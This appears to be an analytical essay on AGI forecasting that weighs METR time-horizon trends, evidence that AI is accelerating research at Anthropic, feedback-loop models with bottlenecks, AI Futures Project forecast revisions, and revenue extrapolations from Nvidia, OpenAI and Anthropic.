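The third row is the most interesting for someone with a late median. It shows the result if the recent burst was temporary, growth in effective compute falls to a quarter of its rate when spending hits its limits around 2030, and horizon growth slows in proportion. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the date from 2044 to 2050, if the 80% horizon is still five times shorter. None of these assumptions is unreasonable, but reaching 2050 requires all of them, and the burst would have to end almost immediately, whereas the latest measurements point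 the other way.

Nobody knows which horizon amounts to AGI. It could be fairly short, because few jobs include a task that can't be split into pieces of a few weeks each. An AI that could reliably do month-long pieces might do the whole job, one piece after another. On the other hand, someone in the second year of a project relies heavily on what they learned in the first. METR's tasks leave out most of this kind of learning, because METR designed them so that an outsider could start with only the instructions. A system might therefore complete a 2,000-hour task of that kind and still be a poor employee after a year in the same job.

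At the current rate, though, uncertainty about the threshold makes little difference to the forecast date. Every tenfold increase in the required horizon adds 3.3 doublings, or twelve months, so raising it from one working year to a thousand adds only three years. If the horizon kept growing at this rate from 27 hours and reached the threshold only in 2050, the threshold would be a task that takes a person far longer than the age of the universe. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 therefore has to think either that the trend will slow a lot or that AGI requires something a time horizon doesn't measure.

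### Judgement and messy work

METR's November tests give some support to the idea that horizons leave something out. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The trial-and-error training behind much of the progress in code and mathematics is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

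Moving the line down a bit can't fix this, because if a model never produces an acceptable evaluation, there is no task length at which it succeeds half the time, and so no horizon to extrapolate. Still, a zero can result from a strict marking standard as well as from a missing ability, and a steadily improving model would score zero until its work first met the standard. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results, but he thinks much more work is needed to understand them.

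Critics had long complained that METR's usual tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences between the tasks and real work that Kwa and colleagues had admitted. In the tasks, a single mistake rarely ruins the whole task, the model doesn't have to compete with or persuade anyone, and the environment doesn't change while the model works. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

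Kwa and colleagues reply that models improved at similar rates on both halves of the test, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is a decent reply for forecasting. If messy tasks are harder by a constant factor, AI reaches a given level on them later, but at 3.6 months per doubling, even a tenfold handicap delays this by only a year. However, even the messier tasks in the test were fairly tidy. For instance, a computer could score all of them, so the result provides little evidence about work that no computer can score.

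Data from inside the AI companies reflect real work more closely. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with METR-style forecasts at 80% success. An estimate derived from the ECI put the frontier time horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work was about 12 minutes, 133 times lower, and Google's was about 9 minutes, 177 times lower.

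The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from benchmark scores for the best model anywhere, and two months later METR measured 27 hours at *50%* success. That would put the 80% horizon nearer 5 hours, about 27 times OpenAI's figure. Naam gets a similar ratio, 33, by comparing the estimates for the same models. That is still a very large gap for anyone picturing an AI that can do a day's work at OpenAI unaided.

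Naam discusses some replies, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The second reply matters because Kwa and colleagues checked that a person could do every task in their suite, but nobody checks this for ordinary office requests. If a fifth of those requests are impossible or too vague to complete, even a perfect model can't succeed at more than 80% of them.

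If we accept 12 minutes as the starting point anyway, 200,000 hours is twenty doublings away instead of thirteen. At 3.6 months each, those doublings take six years, until late 2032. Naam's more serious argument is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. From 12 minutes, a doubling time of about 14 months is enough to delay the 200,000-hour task until 2050. Four months of data from one company can't establish a growth rate, but a few more years of such data would be more useful than any number of new coding tests.

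Extending the trend beyond software is a similar problem. One reader of Witkin's article cited METR's follow-up work on other domains and argued that people who expected the exponential trend to fail outside software had probably been wrong, at least on some definitions of the claim. This gives some support to extending the trend, but the domains would need to include tasks such as negotiating and managing people before we could infer much about every non-physical occupation, as the expert panel's definition of AGI requires.

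### Few timings at the long end

The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of METR's tasks, the time is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement, usually because too few people succeeded. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer that January, but only from 14 to 31.

Witkin also objects to the people METR timed for its human baseline. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour. It offered bonuses for speed, but only to the fastest person on each task, so most people had some reason to take their time. They were also new to the code they were working on. When METR tried out tasks from its own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. A model's horizon would be much shorter if it were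 measured against those engineers.

The critics have less evidence against the doubling time. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

Errors that grow with task length could distort the trend more, and the two critics suspect opposite errors. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, an ordinary professional would need longer for those tasks than METR recorded, and horizons have grown faster than they appear to. Witkin thinks that specialists would save the most time on the longest tasks, which would mean that growth has been slower than it appears.

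Witkin's version could matter a lot. Suppose specialists would be five times faster on the 27-hour tasks but no faster on the one-hour ones. The horizon would then have doubled only 2.7 times since March 2025, or once every seven or eight months, instead of five times. This is an extreme case, since specialists should be faster at one-hour tasks too, but nobody can rule out a smaller effect without more timings.

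Models may also have seen some of the answers. Of the 35 task families Witkin could check, eleven had public solutions and ten more had public questions. This probably inflates the scores, though it can't explain success on new tasks that METR has kept private.

### Half the time

Succeeding half the time sounds like a poor standard for a job. METR's curve lets us work out what a higher one costs. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, β is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours then has these horizons at higher success rates:

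| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is only a rough guide, because it depends on the far end of a fitted curve. But it explains how the same model can complete a three-day project and still need supervision on small jobs. The higher standard has a smaller effect on dates. A year-long task at 99% success is about 14 doublings away, which at the current rate takes until early 2031, compared with October 2028 for the lower standard.

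People also fall short of 99% reliability, having succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks in the 2025 study. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. But people who get stuck in an ordinary job can ask a colleague or try again later, so one timed attempt probably understates how reliable they are.

### No natural unit

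Lewis's objection would apply even if every timing were perfect. He argues that AI capability has no natural unit, so there is no definite answer to whether it is growing exponentially. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but not "50% better". Similarly, a longer horizon shows that a model is better, but not how much better.

AI has improved roughly linearly on the ECI and exponentially on METR's scale. Lewis thinks these are essentially the same trend with the vertical axis stretched. If hours of task length were the unit of capability, the step from Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

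He also worries that the acceleration may reflect how benchmarks are built. People design them to tell current models apart, so their difficulty changes along with the models. A change in test design around 2024 could have made both the ECI and the time horizon rise faster, in which case the two measures wouldn't be independent evidence of acceleration.

If AI first does a year-long task in October 2028, that date is the same whether we call the improvement linear or exponential. But to forecast the date, we have to choose which quantity to extend in a straight line, and the choice can change the answer by more than a century. Between March 2025 and November 2026, the horizon grew by about 26 hours. Adding 26 hours every twenty months gives a year-long task in about 125 years, while doubling every 3.6 months gives one in 22 months. The record rules out the first method, because the gains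 in hours have themselves grown so quickly. It doesn't rule out a trend that looks exponential up to 27 hours and departs from exponential growth soon afterwards.

Nguyen and Fithian come closest to testing the scale. They estimated how hard 228 tasks were for AI, using 26 models, and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. The models of early 2025 had already passed the easier range, so it can't explain the growth since then. If anything, it made the growth before 2025 look faster than it was.

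That is reasonable evidence for using doublings up to about a day. Hardly any of METR's tasks at the time were longer, so nobody knows whether going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 is as hard for AI as going from 10 to 20. It might be easier, since a person who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one. It might also be much harder, because a mistake in the first month of a long project can stay hidden until the end, and an AI company can't give a model a million attempts at a task that takes a year to grade.

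## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, dates projected from a fixed doubling time will be too late.

Forecasts of AGI within a few years depend heavily on the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. If the pace of research doubled once, the expert panel's 24-year wait would fall to 12 years. If the pace then kept doubling every year, the same amount of progress would take a little over three years, and AGI would arrive in early 2030. So a forecaster can think that AGI requires a great deal more research and still expect it soon, as long as AI can do most of that research.

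### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a simple model of research that also works for AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much less computation it needs than older software for the same result. A lab improves A with research labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K:

research effort = L^α × K^(1−α)

growth rate of A = constant × research effort ÷ A^β.

α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with computing, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. When people do all the research, a lab has to keep hiring researchers and buying chips just to hold its rate of progress steady, because A^β keeps growing.

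Now suppose that AI does the research and the lab gets no new chips. Better software supplies more labour, since the lab can run more copies on the same hardware and each copy may also be a better researcher. If every doubling of A multiplies labour by 2^γ, then it multiplies the growth rate of A by

2^(αγ − β).

When αγ is greater than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last, creating a software-only feedback loop. If αγ is smaller, doublings take longer and longer, and progress tapers off until the lab buys more hardware.

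This can be finely balanced. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab doubles its staff and triples its experiment computing every year, and that labour and computing matter equally (α = 0.5). Research effort then grows about 2.4-fold a year. For this to produce the threefold yearly gain in algorithms that Epoch AI measured, β has to be about 0.82.

| If doubling the software multiplies labour by | Each doubling takes | The tenth doubling takes |
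|---|---|---|
| 2 (γ = 1) | 24% longer than the last | 7 times as long as the first |
| 4 (γ = 2) | 12% less time than the last | a third as long as the first |

The two rows describe the same lab with the same supply of ideas, and differ only in how much extra research labour a better model provides. Nobody could measure this amount until AI started doing a substantial share of the research.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2023 successor to Cotra's model, splits the loop in the same way. He asks how much labour a more capable model supplies, how much that labour adds to total effort when computing is fixed, and how much the added effort improves capability. He wrote the piece a week after METR published the best evidence so far on all three questions.

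### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models, but that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to those models.

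The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about two years of progress on this index in one year.

That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's older models scored lower than they deserved, which would exaggerate the later gain, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

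Even the 1.9 might combine a steeper trend with a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up when Anthropic introduced Mythos and no other change. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors.) He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The slope is safer to use for forecasting, because a lab can't count on another jump like that every year.

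METR also considered evidence beyond the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence that most persuaded METR.

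METR kept control of the conclusion, and Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a figure above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. They also note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to look fast, though it is then odd that its public estimate was the lower one. I would put more weight on the fact that METR and Anthropic were reading the same data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than a second measurement would be.

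METR is less sure what caused the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, and guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Any speed-up from AI therefore comes mostly from AI helping people.

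### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

A doubling may not sound like much, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a far larger gain in the productivity of researchers. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her inference needs several assumptions:

- *AI caused the doubling.* Capabilities are improving twice as fast, and nearly all of the extra speed comes from AI.
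- *Only the software sped up.* If training computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the acceleration in effective compute, so they must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up.
- *Labour and experiment computing matter equally.* This is α = 0.5 in the model above. If experiment computing has stayed on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in research effort, or 4 to 9 times.
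- *Ideas get harder to find.* Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour must keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the gain has to be about tenfold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as AI help that Anthropic would gladly swap for staff who do four hours' work in each hour without AI. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers fit ten working days into each day. This speedup achieves much more than hiring ten times as many people would, because the extra people would have to coordinate.

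We can check the arithmetic with Epoch AI's figures, in which effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from more computation and threefold a year from better algorithms. The table leaves out the last assumption, that ideas have become harder to find since the acceleration began.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour gain if α = 0.5 | Labour gain if α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
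| 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1.7 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 | 8.1 |

The middle row is close to METR's best guess, since 80% of a 90% increase is about 70%. Cotra's tenfold estimate is therefore reasonable if one accepts METR's central figures. But METR would not find an overall speed-up of 1.3 surprising, and that needs a labour gain of less than threefold. Because the calculation involves squaring, a modest uncertainty about the overall speed-up becomes a very large one about the labour gain.

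Cotra finds some support in the reports of Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But Brinsa reports that this number came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR called it very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey on AI use, criticised its small sample and the framing of its questions, and learned little from the results. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

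The amount of code gives a lower figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out what this implies if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI gives no help with the other half. Research output per person then rises by

8^0.5 = 2.8.

The estimate stays near 2.8 however well code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, AI must be speeding up coding enormously to produce eight times as much, which frees time for other work. If it is a good substitute, researchers must have moved most of their time into coding, so the gain per hour is smaller. Kwa settles on about 2.5 because AI may write longer code than people do and some of the new code is barely useful.

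That estimate is for the spring and counts only help with code, so it doesn't contradict a higher figure for October. But even if code output had doubled again by October, to 16 times the old level, the same formula would give only a fourfold speedup. For a tenfold speedup, AI would also have to help greatly with the rest of the work, including deciding which experiments to run.

More computing for experiments may explain part of the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computation, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks computing for *experiments* is a likely driver. If Anthropic now has three times as much of it as the old trend would have given, then with α = 0.5 that alone multiplies research effort by 1.7. The labour gain needed for the middle row of the table would drop from 6.3 to about 2.1, which is roughly in line with the code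 figures.

Future progress depends partly on whether the acceleration came from AI labour or from spending on experiments. AI labour can compound, because better models can do more to improve the next ones, whereas a lab has to pay for extra chips. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If a good part of the acceleration came from a burst of spending on experiments, much less of it would compound.

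### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times as evidence of this kind came in. Kokotajlo's dates show these changes, although his later forecasts use a harder threshold.

| Date of forecast | Threshold | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
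| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The move to later dates fitted the early evidence. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario and found that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace. They calculated that at this rate the takeoff they had set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Without counting any help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further.

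By April the group was moving its forecasts earlier again. AI Futures Project lists two main changes to Kokotajlo's inputs. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 after new measurements. He also cut the 80% time horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one, because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, the second change brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

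In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported slightly earlier dates and a new preferred method. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, so the group began extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, which is close to the outcome it wants to predict.

METR's assessment then caused the largest revision. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's more aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define its arrival as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

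They reached that date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July to December 2027 |
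| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share much of their data. Most of them extend about a year of data from one company, and at least one relies on the same staff reports that METR found very imprecise. However, the estimate from research taste assumes only that the present pace continues, not that it accelerates further.

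The full model's date deserves the least weight. The observation fell in the model's 4% tail, so the world may have taken an unlikely path that the model allows for, or the model may be wrong. Keeping only the runs that match the observation assumes that the model is right. The group looked for reasons why its model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. It also found that the date moves later when the runs must also match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

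How surprising the result is also depends on which of METR's estimates is right. If the true acceleration is METR's estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution is about 1.3. That would not have been very surprising, since Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The higher estimate did not surprise Mowshowitz either, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

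### How far a superhuman AI researcher is from AGI

Software could replace all of a company's AI researchers and still be unable to do a social worker's paperwork or run a school's admissions. It would pass the AI Futures group's test for a superhuman AI researcher but fail the expert panel's test for AGI. The group gives a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, so it must expect the progress from automated AI research to that broader ability to take months in many of its scenarios.

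Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment provides no evidence for this. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that the resulting AI will quickly master every other field, because an AI company would have to collect data from outside its own field. Nothing METR saw at Anthropic is relevant to that doubt, so sceptics had no reason to change their view between October and November.

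The reply is that a superhuman AI researcher would work on this problem, and might find ways for AI to learn a new job from as little experience as a person needs. That seems quite likely to help. But the researcher would still have to test its methods in real workplaces, where a year of experience takes a year to collect. So someone can expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and AGI in the late 2030s without contradicting themselves.

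### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, a few weeks before METR published, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the lab's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing and organisational investment.

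This is evidence against treating Anthropic's experience as typical. Google DeepMind has strong models and plenty of computing, so if AI help had doubled the pace of research in general, we would expect to see some of the effect there. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon was growing much more slowly than METR's trend. Anthropic may have better tools for research, or its earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which METR lists among the reasons it could be overstating the acceleration.

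Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. The effect may have become visible within two months, or he may have been using the term loosely for AI that helps with coding. For now, the October report is the better evidence because, unlike the interview, it included a measurement.

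### Would the loop stall?

Ege Erdil, who gives a software-only loop a 10–20% chance within three years, doubts that it would get far even if AI did all the research. He expects shortages of computing power for experiments and of real-world data to stop it.

The computing argument depends on how well labour can replace experiments. In the model above, it replaces them fairly well, and a hundredfold gain in labour always raises research effort tenfold. But a brilliant researcher with no chips can't find out whether an idea works. Economists allow for this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the model above and lower when each input is less use without the other. With fixed computing and equal weights, research effort rises as follows:

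| Gain in labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 5.3 | 1.98 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 16 | 2 |

If METR is right about the pace and its cause, the last column is probably wrong, because it limits the gain in effort from extra labour to twofold, and algorithms are improving about 2.5 times as fast. Davidson draws this conclusion about the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, which he has seen economists endorse. But the first two columns are almost the same after a tenfold gain in labour and differ noticeably only later. Davidson thinks a bottleneck that appears later was always the most plausible kind. He adds that some algorithms may show their value only in larger training runs, so a lab without new chips would never discover them.

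Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against Erdil's argument in the short run. But it is little guide to the effect of a 1,000-fold gain in labour, and the analysis behind it is among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Computing for experiments is also still growing. Kwa estimates that computing is growing about threefold a year, so no lab has yet had to rely on labour alone.

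Erdil's point about data is harder to put into an equation. A lab can generate endless mathematics problems but not the experience of managing a merger. Without that experience, faster AI research may produce models that are even better at mathematics and code but only slightly better at managing mergers. METR's figure of 1.9 is for well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with this possibility.

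### What would decide it

The most useful measurement would be how much computation a lab needs to reach a fixed level of capability, taken every few months and published with the amount of computing the lab uses for experiments. Suppose the labour gain at Anthropic rises from tenfold to a hundredfold while experiment computing stays the same. Research effort should then rise another 3.2 times if σ is 1, but only 2 times if σ is 0.8 and hardly at all if σ is 0.5. Because ideas would also be getting harder to find, progress could easily slow down with σ at 0.8 or below, even while researchers felt more productive than ever. If AI kept taking over more of a lab's research and the pace stayed at about twice the old one, that would be good evidence for Erdil's view.

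For the evidence to support the AI Futures group, the pace would have to keep rising without a matching rise in computing power for experiments. The same pattern should appear at Google DeepMind and OpenAI once they have models as good as Anthropic's. Anthropic has estimates of algorithmic progress and could settle part of this question by publishing them, after a delay of a few months if necessary to protect its lead.

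The claim about data has to be tested outside AI research, by tracking how well each new model does a job that labs have not collected data on, such as running a hospital department. If scores on that job rise as fast as scores on code, real-world data is not much of a constraint. If a company's models have replaced its human researchers but still need years of hospital records to learn the job, Erdil's objection holds even with superhuman AI researchers.

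## Revenue, jobs and markets: the economic case for decades

Doubts about a software-only feedback loop remove one reason to expect AGI very soon, but they aren't enough to estimate when it will arrive. Ege Erdil (2025) based his estimate on economics. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he put the median for full automation of remote work about twenty years away, with roughly a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. Many of his colleagues at Epoch AI, where he worked at the time, expected it much sooner.

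Erdil chooses to extend the trend in revenue at Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia publishes its accounts every quarter, and its customers include big technology companies as well as AI labs. Erdil rejects the share of American income that goes to workers because it has changed so slowly that extending it would put automation a century or more away. He also rejects the general sense that AI is getting more impressive, because nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do an office job.

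### From wages to a date

To get a date from revenue, Erdil needs a level that corresponds to full automation, and he uses the wages of everyone whose job AI would do. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so

60% × 46% × US GDP ≈ $7.4 trillion a year.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

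In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's annualized revenue was about $157 billion. To reach $20 trillion, it would have to grow 127-fold, or double seven times. Erdil found that this would take seven to eight years if revenue kept growing at its past rate, which implies growth of about 90% a year.

Erdil didn't expect that to last. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and then grew about ten times more slowly. Nvidia's growth since early 2023 had looked closer to linear, adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue every quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil thought clearly too pessimistic. He chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

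Erdil writes that the exact figure of 30% matters for the date but not for the conclusion, because any slowdown on top of the exponential trend leads to a wait of decades. We can check this. If the growth rate falls by 30% at each doubling, each doubling takes 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as long as the last. Starting with a doubling time of 13 months gives these results:

| Fall in the growth rate at each doubling | Years from January 2025 to $20 trillion |
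|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| 10% | 10.5 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 30% | 28 |

The assumed rate of slowdown matters a great deal. A mild slowdown adds only three years, and the growth rate has to fall by more than 20% per doubling to reach Erdil's twenty years. The internet is a reasonable precedent for a sharp slowdown, but it is only one industry, and Erdil chose it partly because it slowed so suddenly.

### Nvidia's revenue since April 2025

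Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier and equivalent to $463 billion a year. The table compares this with the revenue each growth path would have implied in January 2025, then restarts each path from the latest figures.

| Growth path | Prediction for October 2026 | $20 trillion, starting from January 2025 | $20 trillion, starting from October 2026 |
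|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage every year | $490 billion | 2032 | 2032 |
| Percentage falls by 30% at each doubling | $430 billion | 2052 | 2040 |
| Same number of dollars every quarter | $300 billion | about 2270 | about 2090 |

The linear prediction has failed. Nvidia added $78 billion of annualised revenue in the latest quarter, nearly four times the amount Erdil had observed. The other two predictions are too close together to distinguish by total revenue, but the growth rate fits the exponential prediction better than the slowing one, which implied growth of about 67% over the past year.

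A slowdown may still be near. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would be a 12% rise, after a 20% rise in the quarter before, though Nvidia often beats its own forecasts.

Less than two years of new data moved the projected date under slowing growth twelve years earlier, to 2040. That is also Erdil's current median for full automation, though he may have reached it another way. His method, with his own assumption that growth will slow, no longer supports a median near 2050.

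The $20 trillion threshold is less certain than the growth rate because it assumes that AI will earn as much as the people it replaces. If competition pushed the price of AI work down to a tenth of the wage, $2 trillion would be enough, and Nvidia would reach that in 2029 even on the slowing path. People would also find new uses for cheap AI, which would push revenue back up. The AI Futures Project also extrapolates revenue, as one of three ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that all three gave similar dates, within a few years. The project and Erdil can reach very different forecasts from the same kind of data because they choose different targets and disagree about whether growth will slow.

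Nvidia's revenue also depends partly on expectations, because its customers buy chips now in the hope of earning money from them later. The $463 billion is more than twice what the whole generative AI market earns. If those customers lost confidence, Nvidia's sales could fall while AI use kept growing.

### What customers pay the labs

The AI labs' sales are closer to a measure of usefulness. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion a year to $105 billion a year by August 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

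News since August is more mixed. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Forlini links the stall to a new model that disappointed customers (*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026).

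OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $131 billion a year at the end of October, up roughly a quarter since August. At that rate, revenue would still more than double in a year. But Anthropic had more than tripled its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone, and it warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. These figures also deserve some caution, because earlier reports had overstated OpenAI's revenue by 40%, an error Mills (2026) corrected in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

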